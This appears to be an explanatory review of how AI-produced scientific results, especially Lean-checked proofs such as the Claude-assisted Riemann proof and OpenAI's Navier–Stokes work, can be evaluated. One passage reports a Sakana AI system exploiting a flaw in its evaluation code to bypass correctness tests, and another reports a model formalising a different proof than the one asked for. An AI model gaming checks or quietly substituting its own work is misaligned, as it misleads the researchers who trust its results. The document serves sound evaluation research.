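# Evaluating AI systems for scientific discovery when their outputs exceed human expertise

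## Why expert reading is not always enough to check a result

Scientists increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work that only trained people could do a few years ago. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Many can also search the literature, run code or operate laboratory equipment. Evaluating such a system means finding out how often its results are right and how valuable the right ones are. Usually, an expert in the field reads a result and judges whether it is sound. This method has always been imperfect, but two things helped. The author and reader had roughly the same training, and the author usually took far longer to produce a result than the reader took to judge it. Neither is safe to assume when an AI system produces the result.

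AI systems for scientific discovery produce four main kinds of output. A proof establishes or refutes a mathematical statement. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry that had been open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). A hypothesis is a claim about the world that still needs a test. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives an early machine-assisted case: in 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by connecting two bodies of literature that no publication had joined. An experiment design is a plan for finding something out. King's example is Adam, a robot that chose yeast experiments that would distinguish between rival hypotheses. An explanation is an account of why something happens.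 Google's AI Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating language-model agents, produced one about how bacteria evolve and resist drugs, in a trial listed in *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*.

How much an expert can check by reading depends on the type of output. A complete proof contains everything needed to check it, but careful reading of a hypothesis can establish at most that it is plausible. A reader can tell whether a proposed experiment would separate two hypotheses, but not whether it will work in practice, for example whether the cells will grow. Reading also can't confirm that an explanation is right, because it can fit every known fact and still be wrong.

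### What "exceeding human expertise" can mean

People use this phrase for at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes people who say a result exceeds human expertise mean that experts could not have produced it. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who said he had never expected to see one AI result from October 2026, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, proved in his lifetime. This is probably the least troublesome of the three meanings for evaluation, though it sounds the most dramatic. Nobody had found the unit distance counterexample in eighty years, but human researchers could evidently read it well enough to adapt its main technique and disprove another major conjecture within a week of its publication.

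Experts can also lack the time to check a result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many run to over 100 pages, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians will probably need years to work out what is in them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his speciality. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step.

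According to Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single proof that an OpenAI model had found. If each of the 372 families took two specialists that long, the total would be roughly twenty person-years without a day off. The case may well be untypical, since the two were in a hurry and were writing a paper as well as checking the proof. Even a fifth of that total, though, would be more work than anyone has volunteered for. Some proofs were too hard for experts to check even before language models. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify it as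 a whole, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

Experts may be unable to understand a result even after a reliable check has confirmed it. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives a reason. They call a finding verified once methods that the community accepts have confirmed it, and understood only if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. The computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem raised this problem decades ago. Heidari and Mohseni argue that it was eventually accepted partly because people had designed its strategy and could follow the program that checked the cases. Some AI proofs lack even these features. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made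 with Anthropic's model Claude. He admits in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that he does not yet fully understand it.

A certified proof stays certified whether or not anyone understands it. In the empirical sciences, though, a lack of understanding seems to be a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because understanding helps people notice when something has gone wrong. A chemist who knows why a reaction works, for example, has some idea of when it will stop working.

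### Why checking can be easier than discovering

People can often evaluate results that they could not have produced, because checking an answer may take far less work than finding it. Factorisation is the standard example. Someone looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 by trying the primes in order will reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt, but checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97. When the product is about six hundred digits long and both primes are large, no known method can find them on ordinary computers in a practical time, but a laptop can multiply them in an instant. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever found the factors or know how they did it. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, therefore recommends building tests from problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify.

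Most of science has no check equivalent to that multiplication. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a measured spectrum is consistent with a calculated one. Whether the claim holds depends on units, probability distributions and sampling assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated because others in their field share them. A checker who does not know these conventions cannot see when an analysis violates them. Checking whether an AI-generated analysis is reliable may require reading the original sources, repeating the calculation or running an experiment, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that the length of the output does not predict the effort required. One assumption in a short answer can take days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may take an afternoon to check.

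Every step of a proof in ordinary prose is on the page, but the reader has to search for an error that may not be there. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separated this search from the easier task of deciding whether one suspected error is real and serious. The same language model did both tasks on a set of research-level problems. It scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single suspected errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad. The model was fairly weak and the results need not carry over to human referees, but they fit the common experience that confirming a colleague's objection is quicker than finding it. An expert who reads an AI manuscript without a suspected error to check is doing the harder task.

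Even where a quick check exists, it may cover less than it appears to. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim in a paper, the artefact somebody runs (a script, a simulation, a formal theorem) and the verdict it produces. When a statistics program returns "p < 0.05", that result applies only to the data and the test it was given. If the script used a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes, the verdict is accurate for the data it used but has no bearing on the paper's claim.

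### When the correct answer becomes available

The *ground truth* is the correct answer that evaluators score an output against. How much they can learn depends on whether that answer exists and when they can get it.

Ground truth is immediate when someone can get it at once, as with the factors of 8,051 or a problem whose answer the tester already has. It is delayed when a definite answer exists but becomes known only after an experiment, a clinical trial or years of further work, as with most hypotheses. It is contested when qualified people with the same evidence disagree about the answer, or about what would count as one; *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* notes that experts disagree most sharply about the most innovative papers. It is absent when there is no single correct answer. For example, two good reviews of the same literature can select and arrange the material quite differently,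 so a mismatch between an AI-written review and a published one does not show that either is wrong.

One document can contain four kinds of claim that differ in how far they can be checked. For example, an AI-written report might propose that an existing drug would slow a liver disease. A librarian can check in minutes whether the papers it cites exist, but finding out whether the drug works will take a trial. Specialists may still disagree about the proposed mechanism after the trial. Whether this disease deserved the effort more than another is a question of priorities, which has no ground truth. A single grade for the report would mix these four judgments together.

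Abram describes a related difficulty in designing tests. A system with internet access may look up the answer to a problem that has already been solved, but if the problem is unsolved, the designers may have no answer to score against.

### Properties to judge separately

Besides whether a result is correct, people want to know whether it is new, whether it matters, whether it explains anything, and how much of the work humans did. A result can do well on any of these and badly on the others.

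Claims of novelty have caused the most public embarrassment. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but other people had already published those solutions. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A subtler dispute followed in August 2026, when OpenAI presented ten new results and stated that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That complaint does not imply that the proofs are wrong. Hypotheses can also seem better than they are. The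 survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent quality than human ideas do once somebody carries them out.

A result can be correct but insignificant. An AI system could produce hundreds of thousands of correct variations on a theorem that add almost nothing to mathematics, as Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out. Results that are both correct and important can still lack explanatory value. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni use this example to show that people may reasonably act on a finding before they understand it, but they still want the paper reporting such a finding to state whether any human can explain it.

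How much of the work humans did affects what a result shows about the system. A scientist gives Kosmos, a research agent from FutureHouse, both its research objective and its data set, so its discoveries are not evidence that it can choose a good question. For OpenAI's October mathematics release, outsiders can hardly estimate how large or small the human share was. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions.

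Readers have commonly treated careful presentation as a sign of careful work. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that this sign is becoming less reliable, because polished prose, figures and citations now take almost no effort to produce.

### How a good reviewer can accept mostly false claims

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims and 10% of them are true. This share, before any checking, is the *base rate*. An expert who is fairly good at judging the claims reads all 1,000 and accepts 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones.

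| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Rejected | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 accepted claims, 80 are true, which is 31%. The reviewer made the right decision 80% of the time, and yet more than two thirds of what got through is false. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *a* the share of true claims that the reviewer accepts and *b* the share of false ones, then the share of accepted claims that are true is

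*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The low base rate is the main reason so many accepted claims are false here. With the same reviewer, 80% of accepted claims would be true at a base rate of 50%, but only about 4% at a base rate of 1%. For nine out of ten accepted claims to be true at the original 10%, the reviewer would have to accept fewer than one in a hundred false claims while still accepting 80% of the true ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of success in this setting, as Nie and colleagues also point out. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 claims unread would be right 90% of the time and would discover nothing. Nie and colleagues instead count how many claims people must examine for each valid one that survives a first filter. With the reviewer in the example as that filter, the number would be 3.25.

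The 10% is an illustration, and real base rates vary a great deal. In the October release, OpenAI reported results on 372 of some 4,000 problems it had posed, or about 9%. That figure is not an estimate of the base rate, because it is the share of problems on which OpenAI claimed a result, and the share of those claims that are true is probably much higher. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders have little evidence for estimating a base rate.

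Larger volumes make these problems worse. At 10,000 claims, the same reviewer would accept 1,800 false ones, and other researchers would start to build on them. A reviewer with ten times as much to read would also spend less time on each claim. If haste raised the acceptance of false claims from 20% to 40%, the share of accepted claims that were true would fall from 31% to 18%. Errors also spread between results that depend on one another. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew shared a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related papers.

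### Other evidence besides reading

Evaluators can add several kinds of evidence to a reader's opinion, depending largely on when, or whether, the ground truth is available. When it is available immediately, software can check a formal proof or a constructed object, and evaluators can set *known-answer tests*, problems whose answer they know and the system does not. When it is delayed, they can test the hypothesis in a laboratory or run a *prospective test*, recording the system's prediction before anyone knows the result and scoring it afterwards. When it is contested or absent, they have to rely on judgement from experts who rate the work blind or from *AI judges*, models that grade another system's output, and they then need to test the judges as well.

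Evaluators can also check how a result was produced. They can rerun the code on the same data, or check individual statements in a report against the sources they are based on. They can also examine the *provenance*, the recorded history of prompts, model versions, tools and human interventions, which is often the only way to find out who did the work. Each of these checks leaves some properties untested, so evaluators usually need more than one, and a second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed.

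## Proofs and constructions checked by computer

Computers can check a mathematical proof more completely than any other scientific output. If a proof is written in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning, a program can reject any step that does not follow from the earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is *faithful*, meaning that it expresses the question they wanted to answer. If it does not, all the software described below can miss the error.

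### How Lean checks a proof

The best-known AI proofs of late 2026 use Lean. Microsoft developed the language in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), develops it today. Mathematicians use it together with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. A very short Lean theorem looks like this:

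```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for any natural numbers *a* and *b*, and the part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from the library. Lean treats a statement as a *type*, roughly a specification, and a proof as an object that meets the specification. To check the proof, Lean works out its type and compares that with the statement. A longer proof consists of many smaller objects, and Lean checks each in the same way until it reaches definitions and axioms.

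The *proof kernel*, a small program inside Lean, checks proof objects. Authors rarely write these objects by hand. They write short commands called tactics, which build the objects. For example, the tactic `ring` tries to prove an equation by rearranging its terms. A tactic may contain bugs, and the language model that chose it may be unreliable, but the resulting object must still pass the kernel's check. In *Lean*, the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), lists the small trusted kernel among its main features, along with the option to export a proof and check it elsewhere.

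A file that Lean compiles may still fail to prove anything. Someone drafting a proof can write `sorry` in place of a missing argument, and Lean will carry on as if the argument were there. Anyone can also declare a new axiom, including a false one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have a proof, therefore asks for the output of a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A complete proof should depend on at most three:

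- `propext` lets Lean treat two statements as equal when each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has one.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same object, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4.

A `sorry` anywhere in the chain shows up in the list as an extra axiom.

The guide's last question is whether the theorem is the one its author claims to have proved, which no command can check. Someone can easily write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it means something else. Lean's syntax is so flexible that someone could redefine the natural numbers and then prove a line of code that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib's maintainers have already checked formal statements of several famous problems. For anything else, the guide requires a Lean expert to compare the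 formal statement with the claim.

Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written kernels in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Running a second kernel protects against programming mistakes but little else. The kernels implement the same logic, so a flaw in the logic could affect all of them. They also receive the same statement, and none of them can detect whether it differs from the intended one.

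Mathematicians used formal checking long before language models could write proofs. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that the four-colour theorem was proved with a computer's help in 1976 but not formally proved until 2005. After referees could not fully verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, Thomas Hales led a team that completed a formal version in 2014. In December 2020 Peter Scholze publicly asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of the argument and doubted that referees would go through every detail. Volunteers finished the work in July 2022. In all these cases people formalised a proof that had already been written, whereas an AI system's Lean code may be the only complete proof.

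### Constructions that a program can test

Some results need no proof language because they are objects that a short program can check for the required property. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which had a language model propose programs and kept the best-scoring ones, found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, such that no three of the points lie on a line. The previous record was 496. Any two points in this grid determine the third point on their line, so a checker only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. This proves that a set of 512 exists, but a larger one may exist too. The weak point is the scoring program. If it lets circles in a packing problem overlap by a millionth, to allow for rounding, a search will tend to find arrangements that overlap by exactly that much. In February 2025 the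 Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote much faster code for graphics chips, then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it bypass the correctness test in some cases. The obvious precautions are exact arithmetic and a second scorer that the system never sees during the search.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would limit how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a known estimate. Many published results assume he was right, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

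On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof he had found with Claude as a four-page note and a Lean library, without an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in a joint declaration that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the full English text. The communities applied four criteria that had appeared on Kevin Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, on 12 November, eight days before the proof became public. Andrew Sutherland also published a detailed log of his own checks. Together, the communities and Sutherland addressed five ways the proof could have failed.

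| Possible failure | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the files do not compile | Dozens of people, including Sutherland, compiled the library | No errors, and the same exported proof |
| The proof has a gap or an extra assumption | Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| A bug makes a kernel accept an invalid step | The communities and Sutherland ran several independent checkers | Every completed run accepted the proof |
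| The theorem differs from Mathlib's statement | The communities ran two independent comparison tools | An exact match |
| Mathlib's statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory reviewed it | They judged it correct |

The independent checkers were surprisingly quick, with nanoda taking about 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, at first hit a limit on computing steps in five of the files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. All the communities' checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. The communities add that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory, as nearly all mathematicians do, and largely removes the worry that the kernels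 might share a faulty logic.

Some of this work was unfinished when the news spread. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two procedures were still running on 22 November, according to Sutherland's log: a recheck of the complete export with Lean's official kernel and an end-to-end check. The communities had already named the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof, so this probably makes very little difference to how confident anyone should be.

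A kernel cannot help with the last row of the table. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function ordinarily has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return a value everywhere, so Mathlib uses a placeholder. Reviewers of a formal statement have to look for details like this. Sutherland also checked the statement by testing whether the proof could yield other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly worded version would probably fail this test.

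Some press reports have understated these checks and others have overstated them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* states that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real problem, but the declaration of 21 November covers that point. The newsletter Understanding AI overstates the checks by saying that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This ignores the possibility that the formal statement doesn't match the problem. Still, a statement of a few lines that many specialists have read is about as safe as anything in mathematics, and it seems very unlikely that the proof is wrong.

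The library also contains a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It does not cover the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians expect a similar statement to hold.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not accepted the proof for its prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved". HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has since moved it to "Active", but this automated summary also credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019,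 so the report needs confirming. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules predate AI and that it has not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The rules let the institute's board accept a less conventional form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it, and the institute is presumably discussing whether a Lean library could qualify.

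### Navier–Stokes, and code that does not match the paper

Only code was available for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also came with a paper, which raises the question of whether checking the code verifies the paper.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that a solution can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. The model took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. OpenAI published a long paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a repository of Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Other mathematicians dispute the paper's origins. On 11 September the Clay institute called the problem "apparently" settled, but it awarded no prize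 and kept the problem on its "Active" list, as MathWorld records.

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the code and found that they diverge. They study *autoformalisation*, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system, and point out that people use the word for two different tasks. In one, somebody has already translated the theorem's statement, and the system has to produce any Lean proof of it. In the other, the system has to translate a whole text, including the argument. A system that does the first task well may keep revising its attempt until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains an error, this process favours finding a different proof.

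They show this with a school-level example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The claim is that *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1, and it is true. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, in which −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²,

which is supposedly never negative because neither factor is. At *x* = 0 the formula gives −1, while *p*(0) is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. The remark about the factors is wrong as well, since *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The true factorisation is

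*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1),

where the square cannot be negative and *x* + 1 is at least zero for the values in question. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof, it worked out the correct roots and returned a correct proof, which compiled. Anyone who took the successful compilation as a check on the original argument would have concluded that a false proof was sound. In a second test they gave the model a correct proof about symmetric matrices, and it returned a correct Lean proof that used a different argument.

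The Navier–Stokes discrepancies are harder to see. One concerns a lemma about a smooth function *F* on a torus, a square whose opposite edges join up. *N* stands for the derivative in one fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹*F* for the function whose derivative in that direction is *F*. The size ‖*G*‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* takes. The two versions of the estimate, with constants *C* and *K* that depend only on *m* and the direction, are

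paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

According to the paper, four extra derivatives of *F* are enough to control *m* derivatives of the result. The closest theorem in the code needs five, so it is weaker.

The difference comes from how each argument adds up waves. *F* is a sum of waves with frequencies *k*, where each *k* is a pair of whole numbers. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by about |*k*|ᵐ. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The product of these three factors is at most about (1 + |*k*|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about *n* is proportional to *n*, so the total behaves like the sum of *n* × *n*⁻³ = 1/*n*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with the power −4, which also converges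 but requires *m* + 5 bounded derivatives.

On this outline, the paper's estimate looks right, and the code proves a weaker one that was enough for the final theorem. The other discrepancy that Bastounis and colleagues work through is larger and concerns a bound on the fluid's pressure. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the paper's does not, and its proof relies on a different inequality, so neither bound can easily replace the other. The researchers found similar five-derivative conditions elsewhere in the code. They also used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches, checked two by hand, and expect there are more.

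They accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They object that the code does not certify the paper's lemmas and arguments, so the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. Mathematicians often reuse lemmas from other people's papers, and someone who borrowed the four-derivative estimate would be relying on a sentence that Lean never checked.

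### Can any system guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about autoformalisation in general. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables *n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, where *k* is at least nine. For polynomial number *e*, the textbook's author defines *n*ₑ as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation

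*p*ₑ(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and remarks that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1. If *r*ₑ exists, the remark is trivial. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, however, there is no such number as *n*ₑ and the remark is about nothing. On their definition a faithful translator must translate the remark when *r*ₑ exists and refuse when it does not, which means finding out whether it exists.

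The theorem states that no algorithm can do this for every *e*, even with a device that solves the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no ordinary algorithm can solve it in general. The proof uses the classic result that, for every program, the list contains a polynomial whose equation has a solution at *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. The number *n*ₑ therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input, and deciding this is known to be strictly harder than the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues obtain versions at every finite level of difficulty by adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition.

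Lean would not catch the mistake. Its library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, a placeholder much like the value of the zeta function at 1. Bastounis and colleagues give an example with fewer variables, the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. The equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*, so *n*ₑ does not exist. A Lean translation can still set *n*ₑ to 0 and *r*ₑ to 1 and prove the remark without an error message.

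The theorem is a worst-case result showing that no translator can always give an answer and always be right on definitions built to be as hard as possible. It does not estimate how often translations of real papers go wrong, and it does not rule out a translator that sometimes gives no answer. The definition of faithfulness is also open to objection. A careful translator could state the existence of *n*ₑ in the formal text as a separate claim to be proved, and a human referee would probably ask the textbook's author to do the same. Slogans about autoformalisation being harder than any computational problem therefore suggest a bleaker practical outlook than the theorem supports.

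In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with some 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who looked at the results. Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurate statement in one book, where Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Brian Nugent found that the material proved in an algebraic geometry book, about 60% of it, was exactly what Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly by asking other AI models. These are forum comments about particular books, and nobody has published an error rate for all 26. Even so, failures on this scale in books that had passed both compilation and an AI review suggest that neither is much of a guarantee yet.

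Human review worked in that case because specialists could easily spot the mistakes. It will get harder as the code grows. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, in September, took 13 million lines. When the aim is only to establish one theorem, people need to read just its statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel checks the proof. They have much more to read when they want to reuse the intermediate results, since each has its own statement.

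### Results without a complete formal check

Only some of the proofs in OpenAI's October release (722 manuscripts, or 706 significant results by Understanding AI's count) came with Lean code, so the rest still have to be checked by reading. A kernel catches mistakes like the sign error behind the three withdrawn manuscripts, because the step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before. But a Lean version might not have saved the manuscripts, because a system writing the formal proof could have corrected the sign in the code and left the error in the text, as with the cubic polynomial.

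The second Navier–Stokes result is a 79-page paper that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof. It claims that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's result. As of 22 November, nobody outside the team had checked it. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the paper's repository, the team had yet to release a numerical certificate on which the proof depends, a record of calculations that lets other people confirm them. Until the certificate is available, outsiders can check the reasoning around the calculations but cannot verify the whole proof.

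### When nobody understands a certified proof

Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann proof, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. He warns in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense", and he says in his note that he is presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. He was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026).

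Certainty and understanding have been separate in other cases too. A committee examined an existence proof for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles. It certified the formal statement without claiming to understand the 1,147-page text.

Some people think certification is enough for many purposes, and their argument is fairly strong. A theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…" now holds without the "if", because dropping it requires only that the hypothesis be true. Its author does not need to understand Alpöge's library, just as most people who use a theorem have not gone through its proof.

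The objection is that mathematicians wanted new understanding from the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao said in a March interview that they prize problems like it partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. A September declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warns that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the field. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a bare certificate is useful, but consider it much less valuable than a proof people can learn from. They think the worst outcome would be for mathematicians to accept a wrong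 written proof of the hypothesis because of a mistranslated Lean one, since mathematicians would then hold false beliefs about why the hypothesis is true.

Both sides can accept that the proof is correct, so much of this dispute is about what mathematics is for. It also involves a factual question, whether people will understand the proof once they have had time to study the code. The early signs are mildly encouraging. Researchers who studied OpenAI's October proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that it used things people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put together. For the full hypothesis, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta,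 2026) reports that one team has compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000. If that is right, more than 99% of the code was unnecessary, and the rest is short enough for a group of specialists to work through, though they could read it and still be far from understanding why the hypothesis is true.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is incomplete, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If its gaps can be filled, people may learn from it why the hypothesis is true before they can learn that from Alpöge's code.

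## Test problems where the tester knows the answer

Chemistry and biology have no proof kernel, but evaluators in those fields can use known-answer tests. The tester hides a law, a mechanism or an effect in a simulated world or an edited dataset. The AI system runs experiments or analyses the data, and the tester compares its report with the hidden answer.

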